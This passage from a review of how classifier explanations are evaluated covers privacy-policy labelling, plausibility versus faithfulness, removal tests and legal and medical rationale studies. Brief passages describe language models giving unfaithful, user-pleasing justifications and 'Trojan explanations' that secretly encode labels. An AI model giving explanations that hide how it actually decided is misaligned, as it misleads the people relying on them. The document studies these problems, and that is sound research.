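In their system, PrivBERT gives each paragraph its single most probable label. A Llama 3.1 model then receives the paragraph and the label, and copies out a supporting excerpt. The researchers trained both models on OPP-115. Because the Llama model had no part in choosing the label, the excerpt may not faithfully explain PrivBERT's choice.

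On the same 25 policies as before, they compared the system with a Llama 3.1 model they had trained to give both the label and the excerpt, and with GPT-4o, which received only instructions. Precision and recall here are micro-averaged, so common labels count for more.

| System | Precision | Recall | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivPRISM | 0.91 | 0.56 | 62.85% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on OPP-115 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 57.77% |
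| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.85 | 0.54 | 52.35% |

PrivPRISM's recall is low mostly because it gives each paragraph only one label. With 683 paragraphs and 1,115 labels, it can find at most 61% of the labels, and its 56% is close to that limit.

GPT-4o's result is relevant to the earlier comparison with LIME because the model reached a mean overlap of 52.35% without any training on the students' passages. A capable language model can therefore find much of what the students highlighted without learning to imitate them. GPT-4o scored 10.5 points below PrivPRISM, but it didn't necessarily select worse evidence, because it was prompted for the excerpt that best explained the label and wasn't told how much text the students usually marked.

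The mean doesn't measure how often an excerpt misses the students' passage. It could be 62.85% even if 41% of the excerpts had an overlap of just under 10%, as long as the rest matched exactly. In the 2024 results, by contrast, 8.8% of the excerpts had an overlap below 10%.

It is also impossible to tell whether PrivPRISM's excerpts are closer to the students' passages than the 2024 system's were. The bands reported for the 2024 system are compatible with any mean from about 32% to 75%, depending on where the scores lie within each band. Silva and colleagues report no bands, random baseline or Levenshtein distances for PrivPRISM.

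The trained Llama 3.1 got only 41% of its labels right, so its mean overlap couldn't have exceeded 41% if reasons for wrong labels had scored 0. If the researchers excluded those reasons, the three means cover different sets of labels, and Llama 3.1's would cover fewer than half as many as PrivPRISM's, perhaps mainly the easy ones.

### Classification on OPP-115 in 2026

General-purpose language models have improved since the 2024 study, but the available results don't show that they classify this corpus better than PrivBERT. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, both current in January 2026, on ten policies from OPP-115 and only the two most common categories. The table compares the F1 scores from their shorter instructions with those from 2024.

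| Classifier | Trained on OPP-115 | First-party collection | Third-party sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBERT (2024) | Yes | 87% | 88% |
| Three-model system (2024) | Yes | 77% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | No | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2026) | No | 74.5% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (2026) | No | 67.9% | 73.1% |

The two studies used different test policies and combined the students' labels differently, so small differences between their scores mean little. PrivBERT's advantage is unsurprising because it learned the students' conventions from thousands of examples, while the newer models had to infer them from instructions. When Aryal and colleagues added definitions of the categories and their details, GPT-5.2's score for third-party sharing rose to 82.4%, but Gemini's scores fell slightly in both categories.

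Gemini's best F1 for both categories together was 79.4%. The study's precision, recall and accuracy imply a kappa of about 0.68 for Gemini, below the students' 0.76. Aryal and colleagues compare the F1 scores with the students' kappa and suggest that using Gemini is equivalent to adding another human annotator, but the two measures can't be compared directly because F1, unlike kappa, isn't corrected for chance.

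Even this comparison is rough, because the students' value comes from all 115 policies and compares individual students with each other, whereas Gemini's compares the model with merged labels. Gemini's F1 against individual students ranged from 66.1% to 80.3%. The right comparison would be the F1 between pairs of students on the same ten policies, but the study doesn't report it. Aryal and colleagues also didn't score any excerpts against the students' passages.

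Many of the remaining errors occur where the students disagreed. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, Brackin (2026) had three language models classify all 3,726 segments in a version of the corpus and took the majority label. Cohen's kappa between these labels and the students' majority labels was 0.63. The models were right on 81.3% of the segments where all three students agreed and on 57.7% of the others. On a disputed segment, a label counted as wrong may be one that a law student also chose.

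The corpus is also old. Wilson and colleagues selected its websites in 2015, before the EU's data protection regulation and California's privacy law took effect. The corpus has no separate categories for selling data or for automated decisions, which current policies often discuss. When Brackin applied PrivBERT to the policies of 123 large companies from January 2026, its labels matched those of the three language models in only 5.1% of cases. After training on the new labels, PrivBERT reached 82.1% accuracy, so the main problem was its outdated training data rather than the model.

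## Whether a match with experts shows how the model decided

When a classifier's stated reason matches a lawyer's passage, it is tempting to conclude that the classifier decided for the lawyer's reason. For a paragraph labelled "data retention", the argument would be:

1. The lawyer's passage is a good reason for the label.
2. The classifier's label is correct.
3. The classifier's stated reason matches the lawyer's passage.
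4. Therefore, the classifier chose the label because of that passage.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because none of the premises connects the stated reason with the process that produced the label.

The company in the retention example also says that keeping the data makes repeat visits "more efficient". A classifier might assign "data retention" to every paragraph containing the word "efficient", because companies in its training data often justified storage that way. A second model, trained on lawyers' passages, could then take the paragraph and the label and copy out exactly the words the lawyer marked. The label would be correct, the Jaccard overlap would be 1 and the normalised Levenshtein distance would be 0. But the classifier would still assign the label if the lawyer's passage were deleted, and would stop assigning it only if "efficient" were deleted.

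If this classifier were replaced with one that looks for the word "retain", the model that finds the excerpt would still receive the same paragraph and label, so it would copy the same excerpt and get the same score. The score therefore can't distinguish between two classifiers that decide in different ways. PrivPRISM also uses one model to choose the label and another to find the excerpt. A single language model that gives both can have the same problem, because it may be able to produce the passages lawyers would cite for a label regardless of how it chose the label.

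A match could still make it more probable that the label depended on the lawyer's passage. Suppose half of a classifier's correct labels depend on that passage. If the stated reasons match the lawyer's in 80% of those cases and in only 20% of the others, a match raises the probability from 50% to 80%. If they match in 80% of both groups, the probability stays at 50%. A separate excerpt writer gives the second result because it has no information about how the classifier decided. LIME's word lists come from the classifier's responses to altered texts, so a match between LIME's list and the lawyer's passage is better evidence. LIME would have listed "efficient" for the imaginary classifier.

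### Why plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests

Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of a judge to illustrate the danger of confusing plausibility with faithfulness. The judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on a prediction that had an entirely different basis. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst possible case.

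They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve people's opinions of an explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also exclude reference answers supplied by people, because an explanation method has to work for wrong predictions too. Suppose a classifier labels "We secure your consent before sharing data" as "data security" because of the word "secure". A faithful explanation would quote that word and match no lawyer's rationale. A more plausible excerpt might score higher while hiding the mistake.

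Explanations that help users make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted words hadn't influenced the answers.

Wrong predictions also make it hard to compare explanation methods. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) point out in *QUACKIE* that if a benchmark includes them, a more accurate classifier will get better explanation scores even if the explanation method hasn't improved. If the benchmark excludes them, it tests each classifier on a different set of texts.

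### Whether plausibility should be a goal

Jin, Li and Hamarneh's 2023 paper on explainable AI (XAI), *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, goes further and recommends against using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods. It cites a review in which 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation measured plausibility, making it the most common of the twelve criteria.

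They mainly argue that a human explanation is the wrong reference. They say an explanation method, like a telescope, should show what is there, which in this case is the model's decision process. That process may differ from a person's, so an evaluator who picks the method that best matches experts may pick the one that best hides the difference.

Jin and colleagues also warn about convincing explanations for wrong decisions. If a developer makes every explanation more plausible without changing the classifier, the explanations of its mistakes become more plausible too. They prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, a person who relies on it to accept or reject the model's answers can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. Suppose a lawyer is right 80% of the time, a classifier is right 90% of the time, and the lawyer accepts 70% of its labels because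 their reasons look good. If acceptance is unrelated to which cases either of them gets right, the lawyer's final accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80%, or 87%, which is lower than the 90% from always accepting the label. In their earlier tests on two medical imaging tasks, plausibility did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions.

One reply is that people can't use an explanation they don't understand. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for intelligibility, and intelligibility as one for usefulness. But an explanation can be clear without being plausible. Jin and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a bee by the flower next to it. A highlighted image with a caption naming the flower is easy to understand, even though the flower is a bad reason for identifying a bee. *A Unified Study of Machine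 Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls implausible explanations the really useful ones.

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) give a better reply in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*. They train the classifier to use the words people marked and leave the explanation method unchanged. If LIME's lists then match human rationales better, the classifier's behaviour has probably moved closer to people's reasons. Jin and colleagues accept that such training may improve a classifier but say it doesn't improve the explanation method. The two positions are compatible because agreement with experts can be a sensible goal for a classifier even if it is a bad one for the explanation method.

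### Testing a reason by removing it

An evaluator can test whether a classifier depends on a passage by removing the passage and running the classifier again. *ERASER* does this with two measures. Let p(*x*) be the probability that the classifier gives its chosen label for the full text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = p(*x*) − p(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = p(*x*) − p(*r* alone)

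Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the rationale is removed, so a high value suggests that the prediction depended on it. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is left, so a low value suggests that the rationale was enough. Some studies reverse sufficiency so that higher values are better.

The table applies both measures to the lawyer's passage. One imaginary classifier depends mainly on that passage, and the other depends on "efficient".

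| Text given to the classifier | Depends on the passage | Depends on "efficient" |
|---|---|---|
| Full paragraph | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Paragraph without the passage | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Passage alone | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **Comprehensiveness** | 0.55 | 0 |
| **Sufficiency** | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The stated reason matches the lawyer's perfectly in both cases, but the removal test exposes the second classifier.

Length affects these measures too. A rationale that quotes the whole paragraph gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, and removing it leaves no text to classify. ERASER therefore removes the tokens that an explanation method ranks as most important, at several fixed shares of the text from 1% to 50%. It averages the results and compares them with the results of removing tokens at random.

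ERASER's results show that the method that agrees better with people may be the less faithful one. ERASER explained the same classifiers with LIME and with attention, the weights a network gives to different tokens as it processes a text. Agreement in the table measures how highly each method ranked the tokens people had marked, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Agreement, attention | Agreement, LIME | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, LIME |
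|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
| Fact checking | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.437 |

On the first three tasks, attention matched people's rationales more closely, but removing LIME's words affected the classifier more. The same was true on the benchmark's other two tasks, which have much longer texts. LIME has some advantage in this test because it chooses words by deleting them and observing the effect, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

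### The problem with cut-up texts

Removing words can produce text unlike any in the classifier's training data. Without "We retain indefinitely", the retention sentence begins "all the information we gather about you". The label's probability might then fall either because the classifier relied on the missing words or because it handles broken sentences badly.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that removal tests are especially unreliable for large language models. These models can give different answers to the same input, and removing a comma can change a prediction. They may also refuse to answer when a text looks unnatural. Replacing the removed words with new text keeps the sentence intact but may introduce other patterns that affect the model.

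Herrewijnen and colleagues report that language models may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing it has been deleted. They see this as a weakness of the test, because the model may be relying on its own knowledge instead of the text, but accept that it can also count as evidence against the explanation. If the explanation for a "negative" prediction is the word "dull", and the model predicts "negative" just as confidently without it, the word was at least not necessary for the prediction.

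An evaluator can reduce these problems by repeating each test several times and removing random passages of the same length for comparison. If the label's probability falls much further without the stated reason than without a random passage, broken sentences alone are unlikely to explain the difference. A small fall is harder to interpret if the same evidence appears elsewhere in the text.

### Testing the human rationales themselves

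The most direct way to test whether matching human rationales guarantees faithfulness is to test the human rationales themselves, since they match perfectly. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied removal tests to the human rationales in six datasets. If a match guaranteed faithfulness, these rationales should have done well with every accurate classifier.

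Comprehensiveness varied with the classifier, even though the human passages were the same each time. It ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT and the most accurate of the four types of classifier tested. It was far lower with two older types, logistic regression and random forests. RoBERTa also needed more than the marked words, since its sufficiency was worse than that of the older classifiers on five of the six datasets.

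Some low scores were due to the annotators. In one example, they marked evidence for an album's release year but left out the album's title, which the classifier needed to connect the evidence to the claim. In another, a comment contained two personal attacks and the annotator marked only one. Removing the marked attack made almost no difference, since the other was enough for the label. Other low scores were due to the classifier. Annotators correctly marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction between two sentences, but RoBERTa couldn't recognise the contradiction from those words alone.

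Carton and colleagues also found that a classifier's default answer can distort the scores. Their classifier for personal attacks predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale seemed sufficient for that label. They corrected for this by comparing each result with the probability for an empty text, p(∅). Leaving out their rules for keeping scores between 0 and 1, the corrected measures are

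normalised comprehensiveness = (p(*x*) − p(*x* without *r*)) / (p(*x*) − p(∅))

normalised sufficiency = (p(*r* alone) − p(∅)) / (p(*x*) − p(∅))

Higher is better for both normalised scores. If the classifier that depends on the lawyer's passage gives "data retention" a probability of 0.30 for an empty text, its normalised comprehensiveness is 0.55/0.60, or 0.92, and its normalised sufficiency is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83.

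They trained RoBERTa again on the human rationales alone to find out how much of the problem came from unfamiliar input. On four of the six datasets, the retrained version classified rationales more accurately than the version trained on full texts. Shortened texts had therefore put the original classifier at a disadvantage. But retraining produces a different classifier, so its success doesn't show that the original one used the marked words.

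These experiments are from 2020, and current models may depend more closely on the evidence people mark. Even so, a match with people doesn't show that an explanation reflects how the model decided, because explanations that matched perfectly in these experiments varied widely in faithfulness.

### Four language models and their stated reasons

Brandl and Eberle tested newer models' explanations for both agreement with people and faithfulness. The 2026 version of their study covers Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews by sentiment, looked for four signs of forced labour in news articles, and judged whether statements from Wikipedia supported or contradicted claims about climate change.

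The table gives the range across the four models. The kappas measure agreement between the words the models gave as reasons and the human rationales, for correct answers only.

| Task | Classification F1 | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 0.98–1.00 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Sentiment, Danish and Italian | 0.84–1.00 | mostly 0.4–0.6, lowest 0.31 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
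| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate statements | 0.40–0.54 | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement was highest where a few obvious words determine the label. A short review usually contains a word such as "dull" or "compelling", and articles about excessive overtime mention hours and days. Abuse of vulnerability has no such vocabulary, and people and models mostly marked general words such as "workers" for it. On the climate statements, even the best model scored 0.24, below the annotators' average agreement of 0.36 with each other, though Brandl and Eberle calculated the two figures somewhat differently.

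Models that agreed more with the human rationales didn't always classify better. Gemma agreed most overall, but its average F1 on forced labour was the lowest of the four models, at 0.52 compared with 0.64 for Llama.

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked more and more of each text and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They compared the models' stated reasons with the human rationales and with two attribution methods, which trace a decision back through the network to individual tokens. They left out the climate statements because there was no established way to apply attribution methods to them.

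The models' stated reasons were at least as faithful as the human rationales overall, particularly for the first 10% of tokens masked. This is good evidence that the models' answers depended on many of the words they cited. The evidence comes only from texts that the models classified correctly, so it does not show whether the reasons they give for mistakes are faithful.

The steepest falls in the model's preference also depended on the order of masking. Stated reasons and human rationales don't rank their words, so Brandl and Eberle searched for the order that reduced the preference fastest. When they masked the stated reasons in random order, the fall was less pronounced. The attribution methods were at a disadvantage because they had to use their own rankings instead of an optimised order.

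Attribution methods often gave the highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker at the beginning of a text, and to details such as the name of a news agency. No person would mark these as evidence of forced labour. But a language model may need the opening marker to process the text, so a high score for it can reflect a real dependence. An evaluator who only checked whether the methods matched human rationales would count every such token as an error.

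The stated reasons did well in both comparisons on the sentiment task, where people and models have few other words to choose from. If "dull" is the only negative word in a review, a person will mark it and a competent model will probably depend on it. A reason that matches the experts' is most likely to be faithful in such cases, but the evidence that it is faithful comes from the masking test.

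### What stated reasons leave out

Even if a classifier depended on every word it cited, it may have depended on other things too. An extractive explanation only quotes the text, so it can't show outside influences such as the wording of the instructions, the order of the answer options and what the model learned in training. For example, Herrewijnen and colleagues report that adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model less accurate, an effect that an excerpt from a privacy policy couldn't reveal.

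A free-text explanation could mention such influences, but Herrewijnen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it reliably will. A language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without a record of how it produced that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision itself. Models also tend to produce coherent text that agrees with the user, which favours a good justification over an accurate account. Herrewijnen and colleagues call such explanations "questionably faithful", which is weaker than calling them usually false. In Hong and Roth's experiments, Llama's written reasoning revealed more about the passage than about Llama, which gives this caution some support.

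An evaluator can look for omissions by changing something the stated reason doesn't mention, for example by adding the heading "How long we keep your data" to a paragraph about cookies. If the label changes to "data retention" but the model quotes only a sentence about cookies, its reason has left out the heading that changed the decision. Overlap with a lawyer's passage can't detect this, because the lawyer marked only what justifies the correct label, not everything that might affect a model's decision.

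### When the classifier sees only the passage

A match with experts is better evidence of how the model decided in a select-then-classify system, because the classifier receives only the selected passage. ERASER treats such systems as faithful by construction and reports only how well their selections agree with people's.

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a version that works with whole sentences. It splits a document into sentences and classifies each one separately. It outputs the most confident prediction as the label and the sentence that produced it as the explanation. For fact checking, the system also takes the claim as input, and one of its options is to classify the claim without any sentence from the document.

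When trained only on labels, the system checked facts with 90.1% accuracy, almost the same as an ordinary BERT classifier (90.2%). But only 73.2% of its answers were both correct and based on a sentence that people had marked. Another 17% were correct but based on an unmarked sentence or on the claim alone. In this system, a mismatch therefore shows that the decision was based on something other than the marked sentences, which may have been equally good evidence that nobody marked, or a shortcut.

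The design works less well when a document contains evidence for several labels. On film reviews, which often mix praise and criticism, accuracy fell to 60.6%, compared with 90.1% for ordinary BERT. Even when the selected sentence matches the expert's exactly, the system doesn't show which words mattered. A classifier that sees only "We retain indefinitely all the information we gather about you" could be relying on "gather".

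In some select-then-classify systems, the selecting part reads the whole document, so it could also work out the label and signal it through its selection, for example by passing on a comma for one label and a full stop for another. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg discuss "Trojan explanations" of this kind and note that they are implausible by default. Such an obvious code is unlikely when the selection matches an expert's passage. Glockner and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying each sentence independently.

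A match can also be informative when the task itself determines which evidence is necessary. Rychener and colleagues used a task in which a model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The reference is the sentence containing the answer, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what the model should use. They confirmed that removing this sentence reduced the model's confidence much more than removing all the others did. Privacy-policy labels don't guarantee that any particular evidence is necessary, because a classifier can often reach the right label from several different cues.

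### Training classifiers towards human rationales

Developers can also try to make a classifier's reasons match those of experts. Resck and colleagues trained classifiers on the usual labels and added a second objective that rewarded a higher score for the human rationale than for random words from the same text. By changing the weight of this objective, they produced classifiers that balanced accuracy and agreement with people differently.

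The table gives the changes for the versions they chose on a hate-speech dataset. They explained all the classifiers with LIME. Accuracy and agreement are in percentage points, and higher values are better in every column.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Agreement with people | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
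| Logistic regression on word frequencies | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |

The two language models gained a little agreement and lost a little accuracy, while the simplest classifier gained more agreement but lost a lot of accuracy. On film reviews and tweets, agreement rose by 0.39 to 1.32 points and accuracy changed by about half a point at most. Resck and colleagues picked these versions by hand based on their results on the test texts, so the trade-offs may look better than they would on new texts.

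The faithfulness results are mixed. Sufficiency improved, perhaps partly because training had exposed the classifiers to shortened texts. Comprehensiveness fell slightly, so removing the words LIME listed affected the predictions no more than before. The classifiers had become better at deciding from a few words, but the tests don't show that they depended more on those words when given the full text.

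Resck and colleagues also compared their method with BERT-HateXplain, which learns from human rationales by adjusting the network's attention. On a three-label version of the dataset, their classifier's explanations matched people's slightly better (73.0 compared with 72.0), but the classifier depended less on the words in those explanations (a comprehensiveness of 0.40 compared with 0.53).

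## Whether a match with experts shows a good explanation

A reader may not care how a classifier reached its label. Someone who wants to know how long a company keeps their data needs a passage that answers that question, even if the classifier relied on other words. For this reader, a good explanation is correct, complete, clear and useful. An explanation can have only some of these qualities, and a match with an expert's text is better evidence for some than for others.

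### Correct, complete, clear or useful

An excerpt is correct if its words support the label, and they probably do if a lawyer marked the same words for the same label. A free-text explanation can also misstate the facts, which has little effect on word overlap. "We delete records after 30 days" and "We delete records after 90 days" share five of their seven distinct words, so their overlap score is 0.71.

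Both measures penalise missing words without accounting for their meaning. Suppose again that the lawyer marked "We retain indefinitely all the information we gather about you". The excerpt "all the information we gather about you" has a Jaccard overlap of 0.78 and a normalised Levenshtein distance of 0.37, although it doesn't mention that the company keeps anything. "We retain indefinitely" answers the reader's question but gets much worse scores, 0.33 and 0.65.

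A high Jaccard overlap doesn't show that an explanation is clear, because the lawyer's words in random order would score 1. Edit distance would penalise the random order, but it would also penalise a rewrite in plain English. Even an exact copy of the lawyer's words would be unclear if the policy they come from is unclear.

How useful an explanation is depends on what the reader wants to do with it. An expert would not mark "Posting" as a sign of atheism, but a developer needs to see that the newsgroup classifier relied on it.

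*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) tested whether automatic scores predict how useful explanations are for one task. Crowd workers saw texts with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed the classifier's output, whether or not that output was correct. The automatic scores came from removal tests similar to ERASER's and correlated only moderately with the workers' judgements, which were also influenced by other factors. The experiment shows that a sensible automatic score can be a rough guide to how much an explanation helps people, but it didn't test overlap with experts.

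### Indian court judgments

Indian court appeals allow a more direct test, because researchers have collected legal annotators' explanations, overlap scores and lawyers' ratings for the same task. A model reads a case, predicts whether the court granted the appeal, and explains its prediction. The three studies below use ROUGE-L, described earlier, and some also use ROUGE-1, which measures shared single words and counts repeated ones. None of them reports Jaccard overlap or edit distance.

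In *Legal Judgment Reimagined*, Nigam, Sharma and colleagues (2024) introduced PredEx, a set of 15,222 judgments in which law students marked the passages containing the judge's reasons. They trained the language model Llama-2-7B on 12,178 of these judgments. Legal experts then rated explanations for 50 test cases from 1 to 5. BERTScore, in the table below, compares words by meaning instead of spelling.

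| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 2.24 |
| Llama-2 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 3.06 |
| Llama-2 trained on PredEx | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 2.84 |

Training raised every automatic score, and overlap by a large amount, but it did not raise the experts' rating, even though the rating scale favoured a match, since a 4 meant that the explanation was comparable to the reference. The trained model's rating was slightly lower, which could be due to chance because the standard error of the difference is about 0.2. Training on the students' extracts probably taught the model their wording, but it sometimes repeated itself or stopped mid-answer.

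The trained model also predicted the correct outcome in only 52% of cases, in a test set where half the appeals succeeded. Nearly half of its explanations accompanied a wrong prediction, yet its average ROUGE-1 was 0.50. An explanation that names the same parties, laws and events as the expert's will share many words with it, even if it supports the opposite outcome.

The experts also rated explanations for 54 cases from ILDC, the earlier collection of Indian Supreme Court cases. These ratings don't show which model was better, because the trained model has the higher average in one of the study's tables and the untrained model has it in another.

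*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) used four language models in a system that breaks a case into separate rulings and writes an explanation under fixed headings. Three practising advocates rated 25 explanations per model from 1 to 5 on clarity (structure and readability), linking (the connection between the facts and the predicted outcome) and usefulness (practical value to a lawyer). The advocates agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 to 0.70. The table also gives ROUGE-1 and prediction accuracy on PredEx, both as percentages.

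| Model | ROUGE-1 | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6 | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 81.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.8 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 76.9 |

Qwen and GPT-4o mini had almost the same overlap with the annotators' explanations, but the advocates rated GPT-4o mini more than a point higher on all three qualities. On the ILDC cases, Qwen had the highest ROUGE-1 by more than two points. ROUGE-1 ranked the other three models in the same order as the advocates did. Overlap may therefore be somewhat informative about quality, but an evaluator who relied on it could have picked one of the worst-rated models as the best.

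The advocates' ratings don't measure correctness either. Mistral predicted the fewest outcomes correctly but received the second-highest ratings. Advocates rated linking against the outcome the model predicted, so a well-argued explanation of a wrong prediction can score highly.

In *NyayaRAG*, Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues (2025) gave the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, seven different combinations of case summaries, facts, laws and earlier judgments. Legal professionals rated a sample of its explanations from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy, legal relevance and completeness. GPT-4o mini also scored the explanations from 1 to 10, using a method called G-Eval. The researchers repeated the comparison on two sets of cases, one of which included cases with several petitions and different outcomes.

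ROUGE-L scores barely differed between the combinations. On the simpler set, six of the seven scored 0.16, although their expert ratings ranged from 3.9 to 5.4. The seventh, a case summary with the relevant laws, scored 0.17 and had the highest rating, 5.5. G-Eval's ranking was much closer to the experts', with a rank correlation of 0.93 on both sets, calculated from the published averages, where 1 would mean an identical order. The experts agreed with each other only moderately at best, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.28 and 0.51.

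All these comparisons use averages for whole systems. None of the three studies reports how well overlap predicts the rating of an individual explanation, which an evaluator would need to know before rejecting an explanation for its low score.

### Fragments from European court cases

Lawyers may find an extracted rationale useless even when every word in it comes from the case. Namazov, Koref and Habernal tested this in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), using ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. One expert, who knew the outcome, selected the facts that supported it. Two automatic methods, MaRC and ISR, selected text to explain a classifier's predictions. MaRC favours long unbroken passages, while ISR chooses among several attribution methods separately for each case.

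A second expert then read only the selected text and judged whether it supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred. ISR's selections failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", and some stopped just before an important legal fact. The first expert had usually chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them. MaRC selected more text in total than the first expert (5,183 tokens compared with 3,959), so its failures weren't due to selecting too little.

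The sample is small, and one person made all the judgements and could probably tell from the format which selections were human. The study also gives no overlap score between the automatic and human selections. But it shows a problem with using overlap as evidence of clarity. If a method selects scattered fragments from a paragraph the expert marked, every fragment counts as a match, even if nobody can understand the result.

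### Learning the annotators' habits in medical coding

A model can also match experts more closely by copying annotators' habits. In a study of medical coding, Li and colleagues gave Gemini 2-Flash a few examples of human-marked evidence for each of the five most common codes. For high blood pressure, the model's token F1 by position rose from 27.0 to 53.8 out of 100. Across the five codes, scores rose by an average of 40% to 50%, depending on the measure.

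Gemini may have learned from the examples which evidence clinicians consider relevant, such as a drug that implies a diagnosis. It may also have learned how much text these annotators usually mark, which would raise the score without making the evidence more convincing. That amount differs between collections. The annotators for this study marked an average of 2.4 passages per code, each about five tokens long, compared with 1.2 passages of about two tokens each in MDACE, the older collection.

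Li and colleagues conclude that Gemini's rationales are highly plausible, but they measured plausibility only by how well the rationales matched the annotators'. Clinicians could rate the plausibility of Gemini's selections with and without the examples, ideally without knowing which were which. If the ratings rose much less than the overlap, most of the gain in overlap would be due to style.

### Low overlap without disagreement

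Models can agree on an answer while sharing few words in their explanations. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven language models the same 1,946 earnings call transcripts. The models scored qualities such as sentiment and political risk and briefly justified each score. The average Jaccard overlap between two models' justifications ranged from 0.15 to 0.31 across these qualities.

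Boustanifar and Mansouri also measured cosine similarity. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If **a** and **b** are the vectors of two texts, their cosine similarity is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the vectors' lengths. Texts whose vectors point in the same direction score 1. Average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.73, so the justifications were more similar in meaning than word overlap alone would suggest.

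The researchers consider the similarities low on both measures, given that the models were justifying scores for the same quality of the same text. They conclude that the models emphasise different parts of a text and interpret the qualities differently. For sentiment, the models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.85, but their justifications had a cosine similarity of only 0.69.

Models can also cite the same evidence but reach different conclusions. In one call, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the discussion and gave a political-risk score of 0.75. Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the same discussion but gave a score of 0, because it didn't classify tariffs as a political risk. An overlap score for the cited passages wouldn't have measured this difference.

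People who agree on a label also explain it in very different words. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used 500 sentence pairs that four experts had labelled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. It compared the experts' explanations for the same label with each other and with those of four language models. One measure was based on shared three-word sequences and another on cosine similarity.

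| Explanations compared | Three-word sequences | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.052 | 0.529 |
| Llama-3.3-70B and an expert | 0.028 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and an expert | 0.023 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and an expert | 0.015 | 0.469 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and an expert | 0.020 | 0.450 |

Llama-3.3-70B's score of 0.028 does not show almost complete disagreement with the experts, because two experts scored only 0.052 against each other. The model's explanations shared about half as many word sequences with an expert's as another expert's did, but they were nearly as similar in meaning. The difference in wording may partly reflect length, because the experts averaged 14 words per explanation and the model averaged 22.

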